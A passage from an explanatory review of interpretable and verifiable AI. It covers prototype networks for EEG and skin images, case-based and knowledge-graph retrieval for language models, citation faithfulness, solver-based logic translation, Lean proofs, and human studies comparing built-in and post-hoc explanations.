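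The network turns a recording into a vector $z$ of 1,275 numbers and compares its direction with that of each prototype $p$:

$$s=64\,\frac{z\cdot p}{\|z\|\,\|p\|}$$

The score is 64 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the start of training, a prototype on the borderline between seizure and another class adds its score to the totals for those two classes and subtracts it from the totals for the other four.

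The system's average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the opaque network it was built from. Barnett and colleagues call this lead statistically significant, but there are two reasons to doubt it. SPaRCNet was designed for 10-second recordings and the new system uses 50 seconds, so the extra data may explain the gain. The 35,740 test recordings also came from only 761 patients, and when the team repeatedly resampled whole patients, the new system had the higher average AUROC in only 77 percent of the samples. A safer conclusion is that the prototypes did not reduce performance. On recordings from a second hospital, the AUROC was 0.85.

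### Eight readers, with and without help

The team invited 13 people to a reader study, and eight completed it. They included a nurse, an EEG technician, and doctors with backgrounds such as neurology, stroke and dermatology. None was an EEG expert. After basic training, they classified the same 100 recordings twice, once with the system's help and once without. The two rounds were two weeks apart, with the recordings in a different order. Three people had the help first and five had it second. Nobody was told which answers were right.

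The readers' average accuracy was 47 percent without help and 71 percent with it. All eight improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. Practice can't explain this, because readers who had help first also did better with it, by an average of 20 points, compared with 27 for the others. Readers also took longer with help, about 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

The help consisted of one similar prototype and a bar chart of the system's probabilities for each class. No group saw the bar chart alone, the predictions of an opaque model, or a post-hoc explanation. The study is good evidence that the combination helps non-experts, but it can't show that the prototypes contributed anything. Readers could have got the entire gain by choosing the class with the tallest bar. Their comments give some reason to suspect this. One found it useful "to have the probabilities", while another wrote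 that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg".

The recordings were also easier than those in a hospital, because the team chose ones on which experts largely agreed. This agreement makes it possible to score the answers, but non-experts most need help with borderline recordings.

Barnett and colleagues describe their explanations as perfectly faithful, since the similarity scores produce the prediction. But the readers saw only one of 45 prototypes and none of the scores. The team also acknowledges that doctors must work out for themselves whether two recordings match because of their amplitude, the spacing of their peaks or something else.

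### How few systems clinicians have tested

*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging, up to 7 November 2026, and analyses 101 of them closely. Only 26 show prototypes to users as explanations. Most use them for other purposes, such as learning from few labelled images.

The survey classifies an explanation as part-based if it shows a region of an image and case-based if it shows a whole patient example. It includes 20 part-based systems and 6 case-based ones. IAIA-BL is classified as part-based, although its paper's subtitle uses the term "case-based". ProtoPMed-EEG shows whole recordings, but it is not included because the survey covers only images.

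Of the 26 systems, researchers tested four for faithfulness, for example by removing the most important parts of an image and checking whether the prediction changed. They tested two with people, one with a medical student and a non-expert and the other in a reader study with clinicians. The remaining 385 papers may include more such studies, since Le and colleagues selected the 101 for new designs and mostly excluded studies that apply an existing design to another organ.

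*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), the one clinical study, had the control that the EEG study lacked. Ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a prototype network's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. Le and colleagues report that the predictions reduced the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations made the clinicians more confident but did not significantly reduce the error further, and some clinicians did worse with them.

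Ten people are too few to rule out a small benefit, and estimating an age is a different task from recognising a brain pattern. Still, this result makes it more likely that the predictions produced much of the gain in the EEG study.

Neither IAIA-BL nor ProtoPMed-EEG appears to be in routine hospital use or to have been tested in a prospective trial, in which doctors would use the system on new patients and researchers would follow the results. *Rewiring the brain*, a recent review of AI in epilepsy care, describes EEG reading as the application closest to clinical use. One of its main examples is SCORE-AI, a convolutional network trained on 30,493 recordings and validated on three independent datasets.

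### Keeping artefacts out of the prototypes

Radiologists need time to mark images, so other researchers have looked for ways to avoid irrelevant prototypes without these markings. In photographs of skin lesions, a network may learn to rely on artefacts such as coloured patches on the skin. With PIP-Net, clinicians can remedy this by switching off prototypes that show an artefact.

CausalProto, from Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, tries to do the sorting automatically. Two encoders turn each photograph into two vectors, one meant for the lesion and one for everything else. Training penalises any information the vectors share, and each has its own library of prototypes. To make a prediction, the system combines the lesion vector $z$ with each of the $M=50$ artefact prototypes $a_m$ in turn and averages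 the results:

$$P(y)\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\bigl(F(z,a_m)\bigr)$$

$F$ is another small network, and softmax turns its outputs into probabilities. Evaluating every lesion alongside all the typical artefacts is meant to prevent an artefact from changing the diagnosis.

On HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin images in seven classes, CausalProto's balanced accuracy was 80.5 percent, compared with 71.0 for ProtoPNet and 73.5 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Balanced accuracy gives rare conditions the same weight as common ones. CausalProto's lesion prototypes had a purity of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for ProtoPNet's.

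The gain in accuracy is large, but purity is weaker evidence that the artefacts are gone. Purity measures whether a prototype's matches belong to the same class, so a prototype of a coloured patch would be perfectly pure if such patches appeared only beside harmless moles. Nobody labels the artefacts, so the system has no direct way to determine which features belong in which library. The network $F$ also processes the lesion vector before the answer is produced, so the displayed lesion prototypes do not fully explain the prediction. Jia and colleagues report no test with clinicians.

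### Privacy and rare conditions

Every prototype in these systems comes from a real patient, so the explanations show patients' data to strangers. A small patch of a mammogram reveals little, but ProtoPMed-EEG's full interface reveals more because it shows ten seconds of the EEG and a summary of the ten minutes around it. A fixed set of prototypes limits the exposure to 11 image patches or 45 recordings, which a hospital could review and seek consent to show. A system that searches all its training cases could display any of them.

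Some hospitals train models together by exchanging prototypes instead of images. Le and colleagues warn that these prototypes may still leak information about patients. None of the prototype-sharing systems in their survey shows its prototypes to users, so it is still unclear whether hospitals can share readable prototypes safely.

Rare conditions make privacy harder to protect, because a displayed case is easier to trace when few people have the disease. They also leave the system with few cases to display. The mammography team had only 41 images of microlobulated margins, which have small, shallow bumps, so it dropped the class. IAIA-BL would therefore have to classify such a margin as circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated, and would display matching patches to support that label.

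Retrieval in ProtoPMed-EEG has a similar weakness. Barnett and colleagues found that only about three of the ten test recordings nearest to each seizure were also seizures, compared with nearly nine of ten for the easiest pattern. A system can avoid forced matches by giving no answer when nothing fits, but only four of the 101 studies in the survey include a way to detect or reject unfamiliar inputs.

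### Plausible matches that are wrong

In one published error, IAIA-BL classified a spiculated lesion as circumscribed. Its explanation highlighted the top of the lesion, where the margin was smooth, and matched it with smooth margins from other patients. The network missed the spikes at the bottom. A radiologist who checked only the highlighted match would find nothing wrong with it, because the explanation left out the spikes.

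Even people judging handwritten digits found a network's mistakes slightly more correct when they were shown similar cases, and clinicians working outside their specialty have less knowledge to check a match against. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust generally matched the system's reliability. Three of these still reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. One of the three also found that clinicians were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice when they had explanations, so explanations can help on balance and still cause such problems.

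ProtoPMed-EEG's full interface has a setting that shows the nearest prototype from each of the three most likely classes and how the experts' votes were split on each. This might reduce mistakes by letting a doctor compare the new recording with the best evidence for a different diagnosis. The readers in the study used a simpler screen with a single prototype, so it is unknown whether the fuller display would have changed how often they made mistakes.

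## Language models that draw on cases, knowledge graphs and solvers

Prototype networks choose among a few fixed classes, such as types of breast lesion margin, while a language model answers open questions in ordinary text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It can also write a reason for its answer, but it generates that reason in the same way, so the reason may not match how the model arrived at the answer. Developers have therefore connected language models to past cases, knowledge graphs and logical solvers, which give users something to check besides the model's stated reason.

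An invented question shows how the three designs differ. Alice, who was married to Bob, has died without a will. Bob is Charlie's father. The local law gives a share to the dead person's children but not to stepchildren. Does Charlie inherit from Alice? These facts don't settle it, because Charlie could be Alice's child or her stepchild.

### Past cases in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives. In *CBR-RAG*, Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues (2024) used past cases instead of ordinary documents. Their library held 2,084 cases about Australian law, which GPT-4 had written from real legal documents. Each case had a question, an answer, a supporting passage, and a list of names and other identifiers from that passage.

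To find similar cases, a text encoder turns every part into a vector, and the system scores each stored case $i$ as

$$0.25\,\text{sim}(q,q_i)+0.40\,\text{sim}(q',s_i)+0.35\,\text{sim}(q',e_i)$$

Here $q_i$, $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the vectors for the case's question, passage and identifiers. The new question has two vectors, $q$ for comparison with other questions and $q'$ for comparison with passages. The function sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The system adds the three best cases to the prompt, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, writes the answer.

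For Charlie, the search might find a case in which a court refused a stepson's claim, which would be useful because it points to the missing fact. But it might instead find a case in which a daughter inherited from her mother, which is also similar and suggests the opposite answer.

Wiratunga and colleagues tested the system on 32 new questions and measured how similar each answer's vector was to that of the expected answer. The average similarity was 0.897 without cases and 0.914 with three full cases, a small but statistically significant gain. This is weak evidence of better legal advice, because no lawyer judged the answers and opposite conclusions could have very similar vectors. For example, "Charlie inherits" and "Charlie does not inherit" share most of their words. The test also favoured retrieval, because Mistral had written each test question from two cases in the library.

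Unlike the cases in a twin system, the retrieved cases can influence the answer, because the model receives them before it writes. But Mistral's answers were already close to the expected ones without any cases, which Wiratunga and colleagues attribute to what it had learned in training. A user who sees the stepson's case can't tell whether the answer came from that case or from training. One way to find out would be to reverse the court's decision in the prompt and see whether the answer changes, but the study did not do this.

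### Agents that store their own cases

CBR-RAG covers only retrieval, the first step of case-based reasoning. Some newer systems also keep what they learn. These systems are agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a search engine. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that improves by adding to its case library, while its language models stay unchanged.

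A case in Memento consists of a task, the plan that the agent followed, and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the system retrieves a few similar cases, including failures, and puts them in the prompt of a planning model. A second model carries out the plan with the tools, and the system then stores the result as a new case. With $s$ for the task, $M$ for the library and $c$ for a case, the probability of choosing plan $a$ is

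$$\pi(a\mid s,M)=\sum_{c\in M}\mu(c\mid s,M)\;p(a\mid s,c)$$

The retrieval rule $\mu$ determines how likely each case is to be chosen, and $p$ is the language model's probability of writing the plan after reading that case. In the simplest version, $\mu$ picks the most similar cases. Another version trains a small network to predict which cases will lead to success, so cases that look similar but have been unhelpful are no longer chosen.

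If such an agent were asked about Charlie, it might retrieve an earlier inheritance task that failed because the agent never looked for a birth or adoption record. It could then include that search in its new plan.

Removing the cases lowered performance on all three tests for which Zhou and colleagues report this comparison. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which here measure agreement with the reference answer:

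| Test | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher (seven sets of factual questions) | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 81.0 | 84.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 22.2 | 26.7 |

Cases from some question sets also improved results on others by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. However, another experiment on DeepResearcher found a much smaller benefit. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 78.7 to 84.5 percent without cases, and from 80.5 to 85.4 percent with the better retrieval method. The cases therefore added only about one point by the end, and most of the improvement between rounds had some other cause.

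Retrieving more cases didn't help much either. In a further test, the F1 score was 63.6 with one case, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32. A short list of cases is also easier for a person to read.

These experiments show that the cases matter on average, but they can't identify which case, if any, affected a particular answer. The cases influence the plan, while the facts usually come from web searches or the model's training. An old case could explain why the agent looked for an adoption record, but the record itself would have to support the answer about Charlie.

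The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) says memories of this kind have high fidelity because they store past events with little processing. Other agents keep only the lessons. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) proposes distilling reusable knowledge from cases instead of pasting old answers into the prompt. A lesson such as "check for adoption" is shorter than a case and may apply more widely, but a user can't judge whether it was a sound conclusion unless the system also keeps the case it came from.

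### A path through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Bob, father of, Charlie). Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, used a language model both to decide where to look in a graph and to interpret what it found:

1. The model reads the question and proposes up to three relation paths, which are sequences of relations without any names, such as "married to → father of".
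2. A search program starts from the person or thing in the question and finds every place in the graph where the path fits. From Alice, this gives "Alice → married to → Bob → father of → Charlie".
3. The model reads these results and writes an answer, with the path as its explanation.

Luo and colleagues use the same path to answer the question "Who is the child of Alice?" The lookup guarantees that the path exists in the graph, but the path may not answer the question, because Charlie could be Alice's stepchild even if every fact on it is true.

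The training method could encourage this kind of mistake. Nobody labels the correct paths, so the system learns from the shortest paths that connect each training question to its known answer. If Alice and Bob had a child together, "married to → father of" would lead to the right name and count as a good path, even though it would fail for families with stepchildren. This mistake resembles a reasoning shortcut, except that the symbols have their correct meanings and the rule is wrong.

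The system was built on Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Its first answer was right for 85.7 percent of the questions in WebQSP, a standard test, and 62.6 percent in the harder CWQ. ChatGPT without the graph scored 66.8 and 39.9 percent. Luo and colleagues also tested what happened when they removed the paths or replaced them with random ones. These are the F1 scores:

| Paths supplied to the model | WebQSP | CWQ |
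|---|---|---|
| Those the model proposed | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| None | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random | 35.2 | 37.6 |

On WebQSP, random paths halved the score and did worse than no paths, which is good evidence that the model used the paths it was given even when they were useless. Luo and colleagues draw the same conclusion for both tests, but in their figures for CWQ, random paths did slightly better than none. Perhaps some random paths happened to include useful facts.

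A score of 49.7 without any paths also means the model could answer many questions from its training. For those questions, a correct path next to a correct answer doesn't show that the model needed the path.

The model also chooses among the results, and the paths don't explain its choice. One question asked for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. The search followed one relation path to the St. Louis Cardinals and from there to two stadiums, Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. The model picked Busch Stadium, the expected answer, but both results contained the same relations, so the reason for its preference must lie inside the model. When the researchers skipped this filtering and accepted every answer the paths led to, fewer than half of the answers on WebQSP were correct.

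### Answers that the graph supports

Later systems try to rely less on the model's memory. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) keeps the model from inventing a path by limiting it, as it writes the path, to words that continue a real one in the graph. *Deliberation on Priors* (2025) reports that removing the graph's knowledge lowered the F1 score of GPT-4.1, a newer and much larger model, by 25.5 percent on WebQSP and 20.5 percent on CWQ, so this larger model still benefited from the graph.

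Models may also use the graph for one part of a question and memory for the rest. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" An agent may find the directors in the graph but judge their nationality from memory, and wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British. The paper's system follows a second path to look up each director's nationality, and keeps only the directors who meet both conditions. In Charlie's case, a second path could check for a parent relation between Alice and Charlie.

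If the first search fails, however, this system falls back on the model's memory. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a score that distinguishes answers that come fully from the graph, partly from it, or entirely from memory. It would be useful to label each answer with one of these three levels, since an answer from memory may look no different from one drawn from the graph.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Clearing the FoG*. An answer is correct if it matches the known answer, reached if it appears somewhere in what the agent retrieved, and supported if the retrieved triples are enough to derive it. An agent could look up Bob, see Charlie's name and say that Charlie inherits. That answer would be correct and reached, but it would not be supported until the agent had also retrieved a triple showing that Alice was Charlie's parent.

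Ordinary training rewards an agent for the right answer, even if it found no evidence for it. To change this, Sun and colleagues generated questions with known evidence. They take a simple question, replace a name in it with a description the agent must resolve, such as "the country whose capital is Paris" for "France", and record the triples needed at each step. During training, the agent earns a reward the first time it retrieves each of those triples.

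Adding this reward raised the share of the necessary evidence that the agent retrieved from 72.9 to 78.3 percent on the WikiWebQuestions test and from 51.4 to 58.6 percent on the GTSQA test. The answers also became more accurate, with F1 scores rising by about 2.5 points on each test. But the agent still missed over 40 percent of the necessary evidence on GTSQA, and retrieving a triple doesn't prove that the model used it. On WikiWebQuestions, GPT-4o-mini gave a correct first answer 68.1 percent of the time without a graph.

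### Do citations show what the model used?

Many language models add numbered citations to retrieved passages in their answers. Wallat and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish two requirements for a good citation: the passage must support the statement (correctness), and it must also have helped to cause the statement (faithfulness). A model asked for the capital of Germany may recall "Berlin" from training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalization.

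Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, cites passages that match the words of its answer instead of the passages the answer came from. They copied a few words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that statement, then asked the question again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model had probably matched words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, 57 percent when it had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when it had cited the passage for something else.

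Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a flaw in the last comparison. The original answer already cited those passages somewhere, so a citation in the second answer didn't show that the added words had any effect. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, and subtracted the rate at which it cited the same passages without the added words. They also counted a citation only if it belonged to the same statement.

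In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead, even though the article was still in the prompt.

Citations moved like this for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on one based on web pages. These rates are well below the 57 percent for Command R+, but the gap is hard to interpret because the two studies used different models, selected passages differently and counted matches differently. The test also can't show that the remaining citations were faithful, because a model can answer from memory and still cite the best passage.

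Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, all trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. On the first set of questions, their rates were 12.8, 14.1 and 14.7 percent, close to the original model's 14.0. Training for correct answers evidently didn't make the citations much more faithful. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, and the agents were given passages instead of searching for their own.

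van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see what made it cite. They ran the same question with a relevant document and an irrelevant one, copied some of the network's internal values from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation. An important signal was whether the document and the question mentioned the same thing, such as Uganda in a question about Uganda's capital. The network's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors.

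They also restored over 90 percent of missing citations by multiplying the outputs of the relevant parts of the network by 1.2, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. This strongly suggests that producing an answer and citing a source are partly separate processes, at least in this small model and for questions about a single fact. If a model behaves this way on legal questions, it may cite the stepson's case because the case mentions stepchildren, whether or not the case affected its answer about Charlie.

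### Translating a question into logic

The third design moves the reasoning from the language model to a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the model translates a problem into a formal language for the solver, and a final step turns the solver's result back into ordinary language. If the solver can't read the translation, the system can send the error message back to the model for correction.

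The question about Charlie could become two facts and a rule:

$$\text{Married}(\text{Alice},\text{Bob}),\qquad \text{Father}(\text{Bob},\text{Charlie})$$

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\bigl(\text{Child}(x,y)\to\text{Inherits}(x,y)\bigr)$$

The rule means that if $x$ is a child of $y$, then $x$ inherits from $y$. The solver checks whether Inherits(Charlie, Alice) follows. It doesn't, and neither does its negation, so the solver returns "uncertain". This is correct, and it shows the user that a fact is missing.

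But if the model adds the plausible assumption that a husband's child is also the wife's child, the solver derives that Charlie inherits. Each step is valid and anyone can check it, but the conclusion depends on a premise that the model added. As in DeepProbLog, exact inference can't correct a mistake in the symbols it starts from.

Pan and colleagues compared Logic-LM with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language. These are the percentages for GPT-4, before any corrections from error messages:

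| Problems | Chain of thought: correct | Logic-LM: correct | Translations that ran | Correct when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial deductions) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter (deductions in more natural wording) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 | 87.6 |
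| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

Logic-LM did better on four of the five sets. On the fifth, PrOntoQA, every translation ran, but 17 percent of the answers were still wrong. The solver makes no logical errors, so most of these mistakes probably came from the translation.

On AR-LSAT, Logic-LM used the chain-of-thought answer when a translation didn't run, which happened for two-thirds of the problems. The solver therefore produced fewer than half of the system's correct answers. The others come with ordinary generated reasoning, and the interface needs to make that clear to users.

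Error messages helped correct the grammar of the translations but not their meaning. On AR-LSAT, they raised the share of translations that ran from 32.6 to 39.8 percent, but accuracy among those that ran fell slightly, from 60.0 to 58.8 percent. In one published example, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below", which gave the solver a readable but false constraint.

### Checking the translation

Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the scores in the table are now mainly of historical interest. The distinction between the last two columns is still useful, and *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a newer system of this kind, also separates translations that fail to run from those that run but mean the wrong thing. The second kind is more dangerous because the user gets a confident answer and no error message.

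*Know Your Limits* (2026) found that translation was the main bottleneck in legal reasoning. Language models often concluded that a statement followed from the text when the solver's result was "neutral", because the translation lacked an assumption needed to connect them. By the test's own labels, the models were more accurate than the solver, but they relied on unstated assumptions, as a reader might assume that Charlie is Alice's child. People often read this way, including lawyers, but a lawyer can say which assumption was made. The models did not consistently state their assumptions, even when explicitly instructed to.

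*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the ways a translation can go wrong. The model may confuse "all" with "some", drop a "not", or reverse an "if". When it translates several statements, it may also invent a premise, leave one out or contradict one. A reader who knows some logic could find such errors in Charlie's three lines, but finding them in a long contract is much harder.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) automates part of the check. A program with fixed rules translates the original text into logic, and a solver tests whether the result is equivalent to the language model's version. If the model had turned "children inherit" into "only children inherit", the two formulas would not be equivalent and the check would fail. This test is stronger than using another language model to assess the translation, because the solver's comparison is exact. Its weak point is the rule-based program, which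 can also translate an ambiguous sentence incorrectly.

The most helpful display for a user is probably the logical translation written back into plain sentences, with every added assumption marked. For example, the family could read "This answer assumes that Bob's child is also Alice's child" and correct the error without reading any logic.

### Computer-checked proofs

Verification can go furthest in mathematics, because mathematical statements can be made completely precise and a program can check every step of an argument. Lean, a widely used program of this kind, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a reader doesn't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote it.

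In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company released a written account, a paper and a public Lean version. Anyone can run the Lean version to confirm that the theorem holds.

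People still have to read the theorem itself. The Next Web points out that the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested. Lean guarantees that the formal statement is proved, but whether that statement matches a press release or a famous problem depends on the translation, as it did with Charlie's inheritance. The risk of a mismatch is smaller here because mathematicians can inspect one short statement and its definitions, however long the proof is.

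The proof also justifies the result without explaining how the AI system found it. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. The finished proof doesn't record which ideas they abandoned or where the successful one came from, and its origin is already disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The Lean file can't settle the dispute because the proof would pass regardless of who thought of the method first.

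None of this matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a developer who wants to predict when the same system will fail, or to a mathematician who wants to know how to find the next proof. In the case of Alice's family, Lean could confirm that Charlie inherits if Charlie is Alice's child, but somebody would still have to find the birth certificate or adoption papers to establish that Charlie is her child.

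## Experiments comparing built-in, case-based and post-hoc explanations

People have to use explanations to judge predictions that a proof checker cannot confirm, such as that a prisoner is safe to release or that a breast lesion is harmless. Researchers disagree about whether these explanations should come from the model's own steps or from a separate procedure.

### Rudin's argument

The best-known case against post-hoc explanation comes from Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop ProtoPNet and the mammogram system IAIA-BL. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation has to differ from its model somewhere, because one that always matched could replace the model. If an explanation matches its model 90 percent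 of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a judge or doctor who can't tell which has little reason to rely on any of them.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different information. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can use race to reproduce the scores of a program that never receives it. ProPublica's model therefore can't show what COMPAS calculates, though this doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair.

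COMPAS also shows how complexity can lead to errors. It can require more than 130 pieces of information about a person, and if staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. Yet Rudin reports that a model with three if-then rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on fixed data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that many different models are often about equally accurate on the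 same data, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is interpretable. They don't think a model has to be interpretable when the stakes are low, as in advertising, or when a person can easily check its output, as when a doctor corrects a computer's outline of the heart.

### Three replies

One reply is that patients may get worse treatment if doctors insist on interpretable models. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, interpretable algorithms can't model many real problems adequately, and some researchers argue that doctors must use whatever produces the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

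The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several prototype systems alongside those for ordinary networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the prototype system InfoDisent reduced one network's accuracy from 80.8 to 67.8 percent, but a newer network's only from 84.1 to 82.8 percent. ST-ProtoPNet, a successor to ProtoPNet, was 4 points less accurate than an ordinary network on dog breeds and 9 points more accurate on birds. The gain on birds is so large that the two networks probably differed in other ways too. Rudin seems to be right that explainable models are not always less accurate, but a loss of 13 points would matter in a hospital.

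Another reply is that built-in explanations can also mislead. ProtoPNet, for example, can give a high similarity score to two patches that look nothing alike to a person. *No silver bullet* argues more broadly that nobody has rigorously defined "interpretable model" and that even the models usually called interpretable need explaining.

The third reply is a practical one, that post-hoc methods work on models already in use, without retraining or replacing them. Rudin answers that developers then have two models to troubleshoot, but concedes that companies have little reason to switch to interpretable models. A firm that charges for each prediction could lose its income if three published rules predicted equally well.

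Rudin's argument is very convincing for tables of named features, such as criminal records. It is weaker for photographs, where the interpretable alternative still needs an opaque network to measure similarity. Rudin and colleagues themselves distinguish between fully and partly interpretable models. If both options leave something opaque, the choice depends largely on which explanation helps people more, and only experiments can determine that.

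### Scrambling a network to test its heatmaps

A well-known test of heatmaps requires no human participants. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed its heatmaps. This erases what the network learned, so the heatmaps should look very different. If a heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned, and may just be tracing the edges in the picture.

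Several methods failed such checks. Grad-CAM passed, which shows that its heatmaps depend on the network's weights. This is a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

A 2020 follow-up examined whether people could use heatmaps to find faulty models. Participants relied mostly on the predicted labels instead. A method can therefore pass the test with random weights and still be of little use to the person looking at the heatmap.

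### What an experiment with people can measure

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge explanations by how much they improve decisions. They start with a perfect reasoner who sees the input and the prediction and knows how both relate to the truth. An explanation calculated from the input and the prediction can't tell this reasoner anything new. With $R$ for the best achievable result, $X$ for the input, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $Z$ for the explanation,

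$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}$$

Explanations can therefore help only because people don't make full use of the information they already have. Whether they do help is uncertain. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

An explanation that increases trust does not necessarily improve decisions. If a model is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept every prediction may raise their average accuracy while making them worse at noticing errors. Experiments should therefore report separately how people respond to right and wrong predictions.

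A fair comparison would also show every group the same predictions from the same model, which the EEG reader study did not do. Keeping the predictions the same is easy with post-hoc methods, because researchers can apply several of them to one network. A built-in explanation is part of the model, so changing the explanation usually changes the predictions too.

### Four kinds of explanation for birds

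In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested built-in and post-hoc explanations on the same tasks. They recruited 950 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk for 19 studies of 50 people each. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet scores small regions of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap is a built-in explanation.

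In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the right one, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the species to make people rely on the explanations. These are the results for birds, in percent:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
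|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people accepted | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Picked the right answer of four when the model was right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Picked the right answer of four when the model was wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | not tested | not tested |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. The gap between the first two rows measures how well they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. It was about 20 points for ProtoPNet and 18 for BagNet, but only 5 for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. On this measure, two of the three built-in explanations did better than the post-hoc one.

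Grad-CAM did best in the distinction task, probably because its heatmaps showed people which answer the model had chosen rather than helping them recognise the correct bird. In a further task, people had to pick the model's answer. When the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM identified its answer 53.6 percent of the time but found the correct answer only 26.4 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Being able to tell which answer the model chose helps people find the correct one only when the model is right.

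Each explanation in these comparisons came from a different classifier, and Kim and colleagues had to adapt the displays. They left out most of ProtoPNet's numbers. For ProtoTree, they showed participants the early steps and let them make only the last two decisions. The differences between methods could therefore come from the models or the displays as well as from the type of explanation.

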